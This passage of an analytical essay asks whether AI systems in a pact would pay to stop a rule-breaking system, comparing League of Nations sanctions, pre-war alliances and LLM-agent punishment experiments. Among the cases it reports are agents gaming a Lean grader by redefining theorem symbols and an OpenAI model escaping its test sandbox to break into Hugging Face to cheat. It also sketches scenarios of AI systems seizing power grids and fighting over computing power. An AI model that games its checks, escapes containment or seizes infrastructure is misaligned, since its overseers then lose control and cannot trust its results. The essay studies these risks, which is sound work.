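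In December, Hoare and the French prime minister, Pierre Laval, secretly agreed on a plan to end the war before the League could impose oil sanctions, without consulting the Ethiopians. Italy would annex half of Ethiopia and control the rest as a protectorate. The British Cabinet unanimously approved the plan on 9 December, but newspapers learned of it the same day. The outcry in both countries forced the Cabinet to disown the plan, and Hoare resigned.

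British military planners had expected the conquest to take two years, but they had not allowed for Italy's use of poison gas. Italian troops entered Addis Ababa, the capital, on 5 May 1936. On 4 July the League voted to end the sanctions.

### What each government was afraid of losing

France needed help against Germany. Italy had played a key part in foiling an attempted Nazi coup in Austria in 1934, and Laval hoped to keep it on France's side. Italy's defeat might therefore have left France worse off, even if other countries had done all the enforcing. Free-riding alone does not explain such a case, because a free-rider wants the pact enforced but leaves the work to others. To win France over, the other members would have had to offer it something as valuable as an ally against Germany.

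Britain feared for its fleet because the navy expected to need most of its ships in Asia if Japan attacked. A war with Italy would have tied up many of them and closed the short route through the Mediterranean. Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, called closing the Suez Canal "inconceivable" because it would push Italy permanently towards Germany. Mussolini also threatened to treat oil sanctions as an act of war. Most other League members could vote for such sanctions without much fear of attack, but Britain had warships within Italy's reach.

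Britain and France each suspected that the other would leave it to fight alone. In November the British embassy in Rome reported a strong belief there that France would send no material help if Italy attacked. When the British Cabinet finally backed oil sanctions in February, it asked France for a firm promise. French diplomats asked in return whether Britain would apply the same principles if Germany became the aggressor, and Britain would not commit itself. On 7 March German troops marched into the Rhineland in violation of the Treaty of Versailles.

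Farrell considers this mutual suspicion the immediate cause of the failure. It explains the winter of 1935–36 better than it explains the original decision to leave oil out of the sanctions at first. The two governments agreed on that in September, just when France privately promised military support, so they were evidently reluctant to risk war even when they expected to face it together.

Other members worried about trade. Under Article 16, members had promised to support each other through the losses sanctions caused. In October Greece proposed compensation for countries that gave up trade with Italy. *A Deadlock*, a news report from Geneva, says Romania, Turkey and the Soviet Union supported this, but Britain opposed it and suggested instead that members buy more from each other. Poland endorsed all the sanctions, *Time* reported, but reserved the right to accept warships that an Italian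 yard was building for it.

States outside the League kept selling to Italy. The United States produced two-thirds of the world's oil, and Brandon University's *Collective failure* reports that American oil shipments to Italy rose fivefold. Roosevelt had no legal power to stop them, and The Nation's *Do Sanctions Work?* reports that the Senate refused to give him any. League members could reasonably ask why they should give up business that American companies would take over.

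The Ethiopians suffered the consequences of all these calculations. Their emperor, Haile Selassie, told the League in 1936 that one government had thought Italy's friendship necessary at all costs, and that the price was "the abandonment of Ethiopian independence to the greed of the Italian Government" (quoted in Costa).

### Whether tougher sanctions would have worked

If an oil and coal embargo could have stopped the war, Ethiopia lost its independence because League members were reluctant to pay for one. Ristuccia tests whether an embargo could have worked by estimating what Italy would have had left if members had stopped selling it these fuels in November 1935.

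Italy needed about 11.0 million tonnes of coal for the eight months of sanctions. Without League suppliers it would still have had about 8.6 million: 2.9 million in railway stocks, 1.0 million from its own mines and 4.7 million from Germany, which had left the League. Industry needed only 6.4 million tonnes, so the government could have made households and other users bear most of the 22 per cent shortage. If they had used a third less, the gap would have shrunk to 0.9 million tonnes, which Italy could have closed by cutting back construction and similar industries or by buying more German coal. Ristuccia concludes that a coal embargo would have lowered living standards without stopping the war.

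The success of an oil embargo against Italy depended on the United States. The League's experts reported in February 1936 that an embargo by members alone would only make oil harder and more expensive for Italy to buy. They said an embargo would work if the United States also held its exports to the normal level before 1935, but only after about three months. Ristuccia shows how much depended on what "normal" meant. If it meant the highest monthly shipment of crude oil in earlier years, about 11,400 tonnes, Italy could have kept its factories running by raising the domestic price of oil. Industrial production would have fallen by 80 per cent if it meant the average, about 2,000 tonnes.

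That working paper covers only crude oil. The published version, *The 1935 Sanctions against Italy* (2000), adds fuel oil and the residues that refineries used. It reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that the League could have succeeded if the United States had merely kept its exports of each product at peacetime levels.

Even so, the oil embargo would have hurt Italian industry long before it stopped the army. The League's experts estimated that Italy had at least 700,000 tonnes of oil in stock and that the war used at most 30,000 tonnes a month, so the army had enough for nearly two years. These figures are hard to reconcile with Mussolini's reported remark to Hitler in 1938 that such sanctions would have forced him to retreat within a week. Ristuccia thinks Italy had enough supplies to win whatever the League did short of force, except perhaps if it had closed the Suez Canal. Closing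 the canal was therefore the measure most likely to save Ethiopia, but it was also among the most likely to start a war with Italy.

Introducing sanctions gradually weakened them. Italian oil prices rose by about 40 per cent between June and November 1935 in expectation of an embargo that never came, and the government took control of oil imports. Ristuccia notes that a slow start gives the target time to stockpile and find new suppliers, while members become more tempted to abandon the sanctions. EBSCO's *League of Nations Applies Economic Sanctions Against Italy* describes how Mussolini also used the sanctions to rally Italians behind the war.

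### What enforcement would cost an AI system

An AI system that acted against B would similarly lose its income from trading with B, and that loss would grow as more systems joined the sanctions. The temptation to cheat is therefore greatest when nearly everyone else has complied. If C, D and E all sell computing power to B, none of them can charge much for it, but once D and E stop, B will pay C far more. Ristuccia makes the same point about oil, which would have been more profitable to supply to Italy during a shortage.

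B could also retaliate, and it would have little reason to spread the damage evenly. It might threaten the data centres of whichever system was easiest to hit or most important to the coalition. The other systems would have made the same promise at much less risk, as most League members did in 1935.

Enforcing the pact may harm a system most by weakening it relative to its rivals. Suppose C, D and E shut B down, and each loses a fifth of its strength. A, which stayed out, now has 30 of the remaining 74 units of strength, or just over 40 per cent, and the pact can no longer stop it. If A had shut B down alone and lost a fifth of its own strength, it would have had about 30 per cent. A therefore has a strong reason to leave B to the others, who have a strong reason not to act without A. This is *buck-passing*, and it would be hard to avoid even if all four systems cared about people.

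Some forms of enforcement could take AI systems little effort. Cutting off B's access to shared software or electronic payments might take seconds and would not require a fleet. But a system with nothing to gain from stopping B may refuse to make even a small sacrifice.

### Sharing the bill and penalizing shirkers

If members split the cost of enforcement, each has less to lose by acting. In the earlier case, where J breaks the pact and any of the other nine could stop it alone, the chance that nobody acts is about 16 per cent when *c* is a fifth of *b*. If all nine share every enforcer's costs equally, acting costs a member only *c*/9, and the chance that nobody acts falls to about 1 per cent. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) considers a different kind of sharing, in which the cost of acting falls steeply as more members join in. If that cost is low enough to begin with,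 larger groups can become *more* likely to succeed.

But members can also free-ride on the payments. Greece asked for compensation after the war had begun, when Britain already knew it would be among those paying. Members of an AI pact would do better to contribute computing power or money to a common fund before anyone knows who will break the rule and who will have to respond. The fund would also have to cover more than lost sales, because compensating exporters would not have protected the British fleet or given France another ally.

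Penalties for shirkers add a term to the condition for enforcing. If *m* is the chance that the others penalize a member for staying out and *s* is the size of the penalty, the member gains by joining when

*Δ* × *b* + *m* × *s* > *c*.

Helping against B was worth only 0.3 to J. If J loses 1 by helping and 5 if it is penalised for staying out, it will join as long as it thinks the chance of a penalty is above 14 per cent. This threshold is fairly low, and the other members could easily punish J.

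A, the only member that could stop B alone, is the hardest to penalize. C to J together are barely strong enough to force A to do anything, and they would also need that strength against B. They could refuse to trade with A, but they might lose more than A would. Similarly, the League's members had no practical way to penalize Britain and France for holding back. Penalties work best on weak members, whose help rarely matters.

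People could pay for some of the enforcement themselves, since they have the most to gain from it. While they still own land, power stations and chip factories, they could promise to compensate any system that defended them. This would raise the reward for acting, even for a system that did not care about them. They would have to set the money aside in advance, somewhere a violator could not seize it, because the people in B's region could hardly raise it after losing their electricity and water. They would also need to pay only for restoring human control, since a system paid for every violator it fought would have a reason to make false accusations.

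## Whether AI agents pay to punish rule-breakers

In theory, many members of an AI pact would leave enforcement to others, but AI systems may not behave this way. Since 2025, researchers have tested this on agents built from large language models. They describe a game to each agent in text, ask for its decision and compare the results with those of human players. Some agents never pay to punish anyone, some punish the most generous players, and others punish almost every offence with little regard for the cost.

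### Groups that can choose to have punishment

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven agents play a 15-round game. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens, which it could keep or put into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally. If all seven shared one pool, an agent got back only 0.23 tokens for each one it gave, so each agent did best by giving nothing. But if everyone gave everything, each would get 32 tokens, compared with 20 if no one gave anything.

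Agents also chose between two groups in each round. In one group, members received another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend to reward or punish each other. Each token spent either gave another member one token or took three away. The other group had no rewards or punishments.

Suppose all seven agents join the group with sanctions, and one of them gives nothing to the pool. Giving all 20 tokens would cost it about 15.4, so the others must threaten it with six punishments, which would cost it 18. If it then gives everything, each of the others gains 4.6 tokens per round. A member that paid for all six punishments alone would lose tokens unless the free-rider gave everything for at least two rounds. If six members each paid for one punishment, they would all profit after one round.

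The table compares some of the results with those of an earlier experiment on people.

| Player | Average contribution (out of 20) | Share choosing the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

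The four conventional models gave between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, gave between 5.4 and 12.6. An o1-mini agent wrote that giving nothing would maximize its payoff because the group it had chosen couldn't enforce cooperation. The figures for two of the reasoning models come from a single run each, but o1-mini's come from five.

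People punished more often than they rewarded, whereas every model did the reverse. Preferring rewards is reasonable in this game, because a reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment destroys four tokens in total. But rewards would suit a pact badly. Nobody has to carry out a threat that works, while members must keep giving rewards for as long as everyone behaves. If the other nine systems preferred rewards, B could also seize the power grid and wait for them to offer it something for returning the grid.

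### Punishment that doesn't help

Giving people the option to punish usually makes them cooperate more. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested whether the same is true of AI agents built on six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model. Four agents played ten rounds of a similar game, and each could pay one token to take three from another. In earlier experiments on people, the option to punish had raised final-round contributions by about twelve tokens out of 20. Among Teo's agents, contributions fell by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

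The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between people and agents. Without punishment, people's contributions usually decline over the rounds, which leaves plenty of room for punishment to raise them. The agents' contributions without punishment mostly stayed level or rose, and in the final round they gave between 8.0 and 15.6 tokens, so none of them could have gained a full twelve tokens. But this limited room for increase doesn't explain why their contributions fell when punishment was available.

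Part of the reason may be that agents punished the wrong players. In three of the six model sizes, agents that gave more to the pool received more punishment. Some people also punish generous players, often in revenge for being punished. Teo's agents showed almost no sign of revenge, and some targeted high contributors in the first round, before any agent had been punished. The largest model mostly punished agents that gave little. Teo warns that the pattern changed with the wording of the instructions. The program that read the agents' replies also counted unreadable ones as decisions not to punish, so the recorded amount of punishment may be too low.

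Other models share this problem with Qwen 2.5. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared final contributions with and without punishment for nine models. Punishment lowered contributions in four of them, in one case by more than half of the amount each agent could contribute. Two models from the newer Qwen3 family never paid to punish.

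Cooperation also differs greatly between developers' models when nobody can punish. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), agents in single-model groups decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute. Claude agents cooperated every time, Gemini agents 96 per cent of the time, DeepSeek agents 64 per cent, Grok agents 16 per cent and Qwen agents never. Qwen agents made 143 explicit promises, such as to contribute a certain number of tokens, and broke 13 per cent of them. A pact among systems from different developers could therefore include some reliable members and others that sign but contribute nothing.

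### Paying to defend a stranger

In most of these games, the agents that punish have lost something themselves. The nine systems in the power-grid example have not, so a closer match is *third-party punishment*, in which an unaffected observer pays to punish one party for mistreating another.

In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) showed observers how one player had divided 30 points with another. Each observer had 10 points and could give up between 0 and 9 of them, depending on the trial, to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The main comparison involved 4,068 AI agents, built from four models, and 1,017 people.

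All four models punished more often than people did. People punished more as the division became more unfair and less as punishing became more expensive. The models punished a division of 16 to 14 almost as readily as one of 20 to 10. Cost also affected them less, accounting for 11 to 28 per cent of the influence on their decisions in a statistical analysis, compared with 31 per cent for people. GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishing cost more. The models also punished more often when the experimenters asked them to report their emotions.

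Members like these would not leave enforcement to others, because they hardly notice what they lose by punishing. But they might be dangerous, since a system that takes away everything a player has over a single point might shut down another AI system for a trivial offence. The game offered no milder penalty, so agents that objected to a slightly unfair division had to choose between taking everything from the divider and doing nothing. It would be useful to know whether they would have chosen a smaller penalty if they could.

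*Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025) tested whether agents punish for the sake of their reputation. An observer agent running on GPT-4o watched a player with $10 refuse to share any of it, and could pay $2 to take $6 from that player. A newcomer then decided how much money to entrust to the observer. When the newcomer would know what the observer had done, 64.8 per cent of observers punished, compared with 48.9 per cent when the decision stayed private.

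These percentages depend on the background and personality that Cross and colleagues gave each agent. Without these assigned traits, every agent punished. The experimenters wanted to simulate people, so they tried several designs and kept one that reproduced human results. The difference between public and private punishment therefore probably reflects how GPT-4o imitates people more than what an AI system would do on its own behalf.

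The reputation that observers gained by punishing was also worth less than the punishment cost them. Newcomers entrusted about 50 per cent of their money to observers that had punished and 41 per cent to those that had not, and the experimenters tripled the amount sent. If a newcomer had $10, an observer that had not punished would receive $12.30, return 45 per cent and keep about $6.80. One that had punished would receive $15.00 and, if it returned the same share, keep about $8.20, so it would have spent $2 on punishing to gain about $1.50. In fact the punishers returned 55 per cent, so they kept no more than the others and were still $2 poorer.

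A pact could make reputation matter more if its members published what each contributes to enforcement. A system that deals with many others would then have much more to gain than one newcomer's trust.

### Traders told to look after themselves

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, set up a market of 18 agents running on the DeepSeek-V3 model. Each agent could produce one of three goods but benefited only from consuming the other two, so it had to trade. It could also cheat by taking a partner's goods and delivering nothing. Ng and Shen told every agent that it owed the others no loyalty and that its only goal was to maximize its own gains. After the first 50 of 200 rounds, they gradually added 16 programs that always cheated.

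In one version of the market, agents could pay one unit to take three from anyone they chose. This version came last of the eight tested. The average honest agent earned 685 units over the whole run, compared with 1,209 in a market where agents could only talk. Ng and Shen conclude that selfish agents left the punishing to others.

Free-riding can't be the whole explanation, because if nobody had ever paid to punish, the market should have done about as well as the one with only talk. Instead, its honest agents earned far less even in the first 50 rounds, before any of the programmed cheats arrived (189 units compared with 318). Perhaps agents wasted units on punishing each other, or traded less for fear of punishment. The difference might also be due to chance, because Ng and Shen ran each version only once.

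Honest agents also did badly in a version with a court, earning 852 units. A trader had to pay one unit to file a complaint and risked a fine if the complaint failed, and few cheats faced a case. Agents did better, earning 1,352 units, when they could stop trading with a cheat and look for new partners. They did better still with a neutral mediator that carried out trades for both sides.

Exclusion also worked in a second experiment by Cross and colleagues. Groups of four agents played a game with a common pool and could warn each other's future partners about free-riders. In one version they could also vote to exclude a player for one round, during which that player earned nothing. Voting was free, and two votes were enough to exclude someone. Agents told to think about their long-term earnings contributed most when they could vote, as people had in the original experiment.

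Members of an AI pact might therefore do better to start by refusing to deal with a violator than with punishment that drains their own resources. But refusing to trade may not be enough to make a system give up a power grid it already controls, and somebody would then have to use their own resources to take stronger action.

Agents can also misuse enforcement. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) found that misaligned agents exploited simple penalty systems to gain an advantage over competitors, although nobody had trained or told them to. Better-designed systems resisted this in all three simulated environments tested, while still penalizing real offences at similar or lower cost.

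### Why the experiments disagree

Instructions probably explain much of why some agents punish eagerly and others reluctantly. Ng and Shen told their agents to be selfish. Liu and colleagues showed each agent an unfair division and asked whether to punish it, which makes the moral question hard to miss. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) argues that much of the research on norms among AI agents either looks for human psychology in them or instructs them what to care about. Neither approach shows what the agents would care about otherwise.

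Anagnou and Salge suggest a test instead. Researchers would find a regular pattern of behaviour in a group of agents, then remove the agents' means of rewarding or punishing each other. If the pattern disappears, sanctions were maintaining it. If it survives, something else may be responsible, such as the agents' training. For a pact, this would help distinguish systems that leave people alone because other systems might punish them from systems that would do so anyway.

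The stakes in the games are also tiny. An agent that gives up two tokens loses nothing it could have used after the game, and the player it punishes can't destroy its data centre. Willingness to spend tokens is therefore weak evidence that a system would give up a fifth of its strength to stop B.

Most of these experiments also used older models, such as GPT-4o, o1-mini and Qwen 2.5, which are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that reasoning models gave less to the pool, and Liu and colleagues found that reasoning models focused more on the cost of punishing than conventional ones. More capable systems may therefore behave more like the calculating members that the theory of free-riding describes. But developers have changed their training methods since then, so newer models could differ in either direction.

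None of these experiments made humanity the victim, so they don't show whether an AI system would punish another for harming people, particularly if the two had worked together and the offender offered it a share of the proceeds. In a closer test, agents from several developers would do real work with a limited supply of computing power. One agent would be able to take something from the people it served, and the others would have to give up some of their own computing power to stop it.

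### A hundred agents and a faulty grader

Google DeepMind came closer to such a test by accident. *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026) describes an experiment on how a large group of agents would collaborate on mathematics, in which some agents cheated and others tried to stop them. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, and The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* give detailed accounts.

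The researchers asked 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, to prove 71 mathematical statements. The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. They could post on a public board, send each other private messages and read a shared library of every proof the automatic grader had accepted. The first agent to submit an accepted proof permanently claimed that problem. The researchers instructed the agents not to cheat and warned that any agent that tried to bypass the check would get no credit.

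In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 problems honestly. Then an agent called prover-theta found that the grader let it redefine the symbols in a theorem. It could keep the wording of an unproved statement but change what the symbols meant, so that the statement became trivially true. The grader accepted the result and the library published it, which showed every other agent how to do the same. Within 27 minutes the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

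Nine of the 100 agents cheated without hesitation. Another five refused at first and then joined in. Twenty-four objected, and the other 62 never noticed, because the problems disappeared while they were still working on them.

Some of the objectors put considerable effort into objecting. Prover-beta examined the library, told three other agents that they had been cheated, filed formal reports demanding disqualifications and stopped proving theorems until someone restored order. Prover-rho confirmed that the trick worked, declined to use it, warned everyone on the public board and quit. Prover-phi guessed that the exercise was a test of the agents' honesty and asked the organizers to cancel the cheaters' credit and reopen the problems. Several agents, including some that had cheated, also proposed fixes to the grader.

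None of this stopped the cheating. The agents had no way to challenge a false proof, remove it from the library or penalize whoever had submitted it. They sent their complaints to an address they thought reached the organizers directly, but nobody read the messages until the run was over.

Of the 38 agents that knew about the trick, 24 objected and 14 used it. If all the agents were equally strong, the objectors together were about 1.7 times as strong as the cheats, which is more than the 1.5 times assumed earlier for a coalition against a violator. A simple vote to remove false proofs might have been enough if the objectors could have held it before the problems ran out.

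It is less clear whether the objectors would have punished anyone at a loss to themselves. An agent loses almost nothing by complaining. If it boycotts, it gives up the chance to solve more problems, but this hurts only the agent itself and leaves more problems for the cheats. The objectors also had a selfish reason to complain, since the cheats were taking problems that they could have solved. The cheating also harmed the organizers, who wanted real proofs, but the experiment can't distinguish concern for them from annoyance at losing.

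The five agents that changed their minds show how an unenforced rule can lose support. One concluded from the others' success that the warning about zero credit "now appears to be a bluff". Others gave up after cheats repeatedly took problems they had been working on honestly. In a pact, a system that saw B keep the power grid without penalty might decide it could take something too.

All 100 agents ran on the same model, yet some cheated and others objected. The Next Web reports similar behaviour in independent runs. This is some evidence against the earlier assumption that copies of a model tend to act alike. The agents had been assigned different personalities and had seen different things, which was apparently enough to set them against each other. Some copies of a misaligned system might likewise report it, although a flaw deeper than a temptation to cheat might affect them all.

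The DeepMind researchers recommend giving agents ways to settle disputes and making penalties grow with the offence. They don't recommend cutting off communication. The trick spread through the library, but the objectors also used the library to discover the fraud and prove it.

### What developers tell their models to do

The agents that objected had not been told to police each other. But developers have written rules for how their models should behave, and these rules affect what a model does when it sees another AI system misbehave.

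In the January 2026 version of its constitution for the Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude not to take part in dangerous or uncontrolled behaviour by other AI systems, and to report it to the people Claude answers to without being asked. The constitution also contains a few absolute prohibitions, which limit only Claude's own actions. For example, Claude must never help anyone make a biological weapon, but that prohibition doesn't oblige it to stop others from making one.

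OpenAI is more reluctant to let its models intervene. Its *Model Spec* (2025) calls the assistant "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers" and tells it not to adopt goals of its own, including enforcing laws or morality. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also opposes training models to choose which instructions to obey based on their own view of what is good for society.

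These rules make sense while people can still control AI systems. An agent that punished a division of 16 to 14 as harshly as one of 20 to 10 would do a lot of harm if it could act on its own judgement outside a game. But a model that follows these rules is not yet a member of a pact. If C ran under Anthropic's rule and saw B seize the power grid, it would tell its operators and leave the decision to them. Under OpenAI's rules, it would need instructions before acting against B.

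Reporting works only if someone reads the report and can act on it in time. The agents in DeepMind's experiment reported the cheating to people who weren't reading, and the last problem was gone within half an hour. Developers could reduce this risk by authorizing a few limited measures in advance. They might instruct C to stop selling computing power to any system that locks human operators out of a grid, and to resume only when the operators confirm they are back in control. C would then be following its developer's instructions rather than its own view of justice. Other developers would have to give their systems similar instructions; otherwise B could buy computing power from D.

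## Being dragged into a war, or leaving it to others

An AI system required to respond to every violation could end up in a major fight over something trivial. Political scientists call this chain-ganging, after prisoners shackled together at the ankle. A system free to choose whether to respond could wait while the others wore each other out. This is called buck-passing, and A had good reason to try it when B broke the pact. European governments made the mistake of chain-ganging before the First World War and buck-passing before the Second, although Germany threatened much the same group of powers both times.

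Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, try to explain the difference. They start from Kenneth Waltz's theory that a world of several great powers is prone to both errors. Allies of similar strength can't afford to lose each other, so none can restrain a reckless partner by threatening to stay out. But each power can also hope that another will deal with a threat. This theory can't predict which error will happen, so Christensen and Snyder add another variable, whether governments *believe* that attack or defence has the advantage.

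If attack seems easy, an ally may lose within weeks, so later help would be useless. Governments therefore promise support in advance, whatever the quarrel is about, and fight at full strength from the first day. If defence seems strong, the victim can probably hold out alone, and even a victorious aggressor will finish the war exhausted, so other governments can wait at little risk.

### Rushing to help in 1914

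Germany's Schlieffen Plan called for a quick victory over France before the army turned on Russia. Any war with Russia over the Balkans would therefore begin with an attack on France. The plan also left few German troops facing Russia in the opening weeks, which made Germany more dependent on Austria-Hungary.

France gave Russia only weak support in a 1909 dispute over Bosnia. After a confrontation with Germany over Morocco in 1911, French leaders thought war was almost inevitable, and they feared losing Russia's help more than joining Russia's quarrels. When Austria mobilized part of its army during a Balkan crisis in 1912, the French defence minister complained to the Russian military attaché that Russia was responding too weakly.

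Russia's behaviour is the best evidence for the theory. Russian officers came to expect that Germany would attack France first, so they had an excellent chance to wait. In 1910 they still insisted on completing mobilization before attacking, but they then began to fear that France would collapse at once and leave Germany free to turn east. In August 1914 Russia invaded East Prussia before its supply trains were ready, and it lost an army of 100,000 men at Tannenberg. Britain felt safer behind the English Channel and planned to send only about four divisions at first.

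### Waiting for others in 1938–40

In September 1938 Hitler demanded part of Czechoslovakia, which had 34 good divisions and strong border fortifications. Christensen and Snyder report that an invasion would have taken most of the German army and left eight divisions facing France, outnumbered seven to one. Germany's western fortifications then had 517 bunkers. France did not fight, because Britain offered no help. A year later France went to war over Poland, when Germany had 35 divisions in the west and 11,283 bunkers. By then Germany had also taken over Czechoslovakia's arms industry.

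France changed its mind because Britain did. French leaders believed they would lose a long war alone but could win a defensive one with Britain's help. Britain counted on French defences and hoped to contribute as little as possible.

Stalin said in March 1939 that the Soviet Union would not pull other countries' chestnuts out of the fire. He expected Britain and France to hold out against Germany for a long time. When France collapsed in 1940, according to Khrushchev, he asked his colleagues, "Couldn't they put up any resistance at all?"

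The leaders of 1914 expected a short war because they remembered short ones, but they got four years of trench warfare. That experience led the leaders of the 1930s to expect trench warfare again, and they faced fast-moving tanks instead. Hitler could therefore defeat his opponents one at a time, and by 1941 Germany was getting 40 per cent of its steel from outside its 1937 borders.

### Whether alliances dragged anyone into war

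Beliefs about attack and defence may have been excuses for states' choices as much as causes of them. In 1938 the French commander Maurice Gamelin warned French politicians that an attack on the German fortifications would be "a modernized Somme", but he assured the British prime minister that a joint offensive would succeed. Christensen and Snyder concede that the wish to leave the fighting to others often shaped such estimates. They still think France and Britain sincerely believed that together they could hold Germany off.

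In chain-ganging, as E-International Relations describes it, a peaceful ally (the dove) can't risk losing an aggressive one (the hawk). The hawk knows this and behaves recklessly, and the dove reluctantly follows it into war. Tierney (2011), in *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?*, argues that this logic is flawed and that chain-ganging did not cause the outbreak of war in 1914.

There are good reasons to doubt that alliances dragged their members into war in 1914. Allies had held each other back before, as the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online recounts. Russia backed down in 1909 after Britain and France signalled that they would not support it, and Germany restrained Austria in the winter of 1912–13. In July 1914 Germany instead gave Austria a "blank cheque", a promise of support whatever Austria did to Serbia. Germany showed little reluctance, making no attempt to slow Austria down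 until the end of the month. Zagare's *After Sarajevo* offers a game-theoretic model in which giving a weaker ally this much control can be rational. Italy was in the same alliance as Germany and Austria but stayed neutral.

Christensen and Snyder replied in *Multipolarity, Perceptions, and the Tragedy of 1914* (2011) that they had never tried to explain why wars begin, only why they spread across Europe. Their original article was less careful, calling the First World War "largely the result of a spiral process" driven by alliances. But the narrower claim is more plausible. *Economic Interdependence and the First World War* (Gartzke and Lupu, 2011) also finds that the war began in a part of Europe with few economic ties and that alliances drew in the powers with close economic ties.

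The narrower claim is enough to worry a pact's designers, because a pact deliberately brings in members with no quarrel of their own. But the evidence comes mostly from two wars among neighbouring land powers. Christensen and Snyder expected their theory to work less well where sea and air power mattered more, and AI systems that attack each other through networks have no borders.

### When the enforcer ends up weaker

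Stalin wanted to save money and soldiers, but he also wanted his country to still be strong when the others were exhausted. He had said in 1925 that if war came, the Soviet Union would have to act, "but we shall be the last to do so".

Suppose three AI systems, X, Y and Z, have strengths of 30, 35 and 35, and X breaks the pact. Y is only slightly stronger than X, so it can stop X alone but loses 15 in the fight.

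| Who stops X | Y's strength afterwards | Z's strength afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Y alone | 20 | 35 |
| Z alone | 35 | 20 |
| Both, sharing the loss | 27.5 | 27.5 |

If Y acts alone, it ends up with 20, while its rival Z still has 35. Restraining Z takes 52.5 at the ratio of 1.5 to 1 assumed earlier. X and Y together had 65 before the fight, but Y has now lost strength and disabled X, the only other system that could have helped it against Z.

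This makes shirking harder to prevent than if Z only wanted to save resources. Z gains more the more Y loses, so it may withhold a warning about X's plans even if passing it on would take no resources. An ordinary free-rider would pass it on, because it would be glad to see Y win with few losses. Compensating Y for its losses wouldn't solve the problem either, unless the compensation restored the balance. Z would have to give Y 7.5 units of strength, perhaps as data centres, and after the fight Y would be too weak to make it do so.

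Y could make up its losses by keeping X's computing power. If Y captured all of it, Y would have 50 to Z's 35. Enforcement would then be attractive, but Z would have to join quickly to get a share or to stop Y from becoming dominant. Whether the two systems pass the buck or race to attack could therefore depend on who keeps the violator's computing power.

Even the fairest result in the table leaves two equal systems, and neither can restrain the other. It would be safer to make X return what it took but let it keep most of its strength.

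### Attack and defence between AI systems

Experts disagree about which side AI helps in cyber operations. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) expects attackers to benefit more in the near term. An attacker needs only one weakness, and AI can reduce much of the work of finding and exploiting it to fewer, faster steps. Defenders have to check alarms, coordinate teams and repair software without breaking it, which is harder to speed up. In the longer run, defenders may gain from AI that continuously inspects and repairs their systems.

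Maschmeyer (2025), in *Deception and Detection*, thinks AI is already more useful to defenders than to attackers, because it is good at recognizing patterns and bad at the creative deception that sophisticated attacks require. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, he applies this argument to a case in which an OpenAI model escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to cheat on a test. The model took 17,600 actions in four days, and Hugging Face detected it almost immediately with the help of AI agents. But the model had also found a previously unknown flaw in the test environment, which suggests that AI attackers are more creative than Maschmeyer thinks.

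*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists forty-four possible effects of AI on cyber conflict and concludes that no single answer covers them all. The National Academies say no widely accepted way exists to measure how well AI attacks or defends. Members of a pact would therefore have to act on their beliefs about whether attack or defense has the advantage, as governments did in 1914 and 1938.

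Computing power is also physically vulnerable. In March 2026 drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a site in Bahrain. Six months later, Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) reported that the company could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE. Data stored only in Bahrain was lost. Most customers of the UAE sites had been able to resume work elsewhere from backups or copies. An AI system with copies in many places might similarly survive the loss of any one site, so it could be hard to eliminate even if its computing power was easy to destroy.

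If members believed attack had the advantage, they might rush to defend each other. Suppose B, which has a strength of 20 in the ten-system example, locks the operators out of a power grid for eleven minutes, one minute over the limit. C, with 12, attacks B's data centres. If B won and captured C's computing power, it could have up to 32 and overtake A, which has 30. A therefore joins in, and so does D, fearing it would be next. The lockout has already ended, but the four systems now fighting hold 72 per cent of all strength.

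None of them joined to help people. If B had kept the power grid and attacked nobody, A and D would have had less reason to respond, even if they believed that attackers had the advantage, because a grid is not an ally whose defeat would leave them exposed. They would have had a selfish reason to intervene only if the grid made B much stronger, as Czechoslovakia's factories made Germany stronger.

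If members believed that defence had the advantage, each would feel safe from B and could leave people to deal with it. This is not necessarily dangerous if B believes the same. Christensen and Snyder note that Germany attacked nobody in the late 1880s because each of its neighbours looked too strong to conquer. In the 1930s, however, Germany's opponents were more convinced than Hitler that defence had the advantage. The AI equivalent of the 1930s would be a violator that thinks human infrastructure is easy to seize, while the other systems think they themselves are impossible to defeat. Both could be right, since people may defend their power grids much less well than AI systems defend their data centres.

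### A fight that harms people more than the violation

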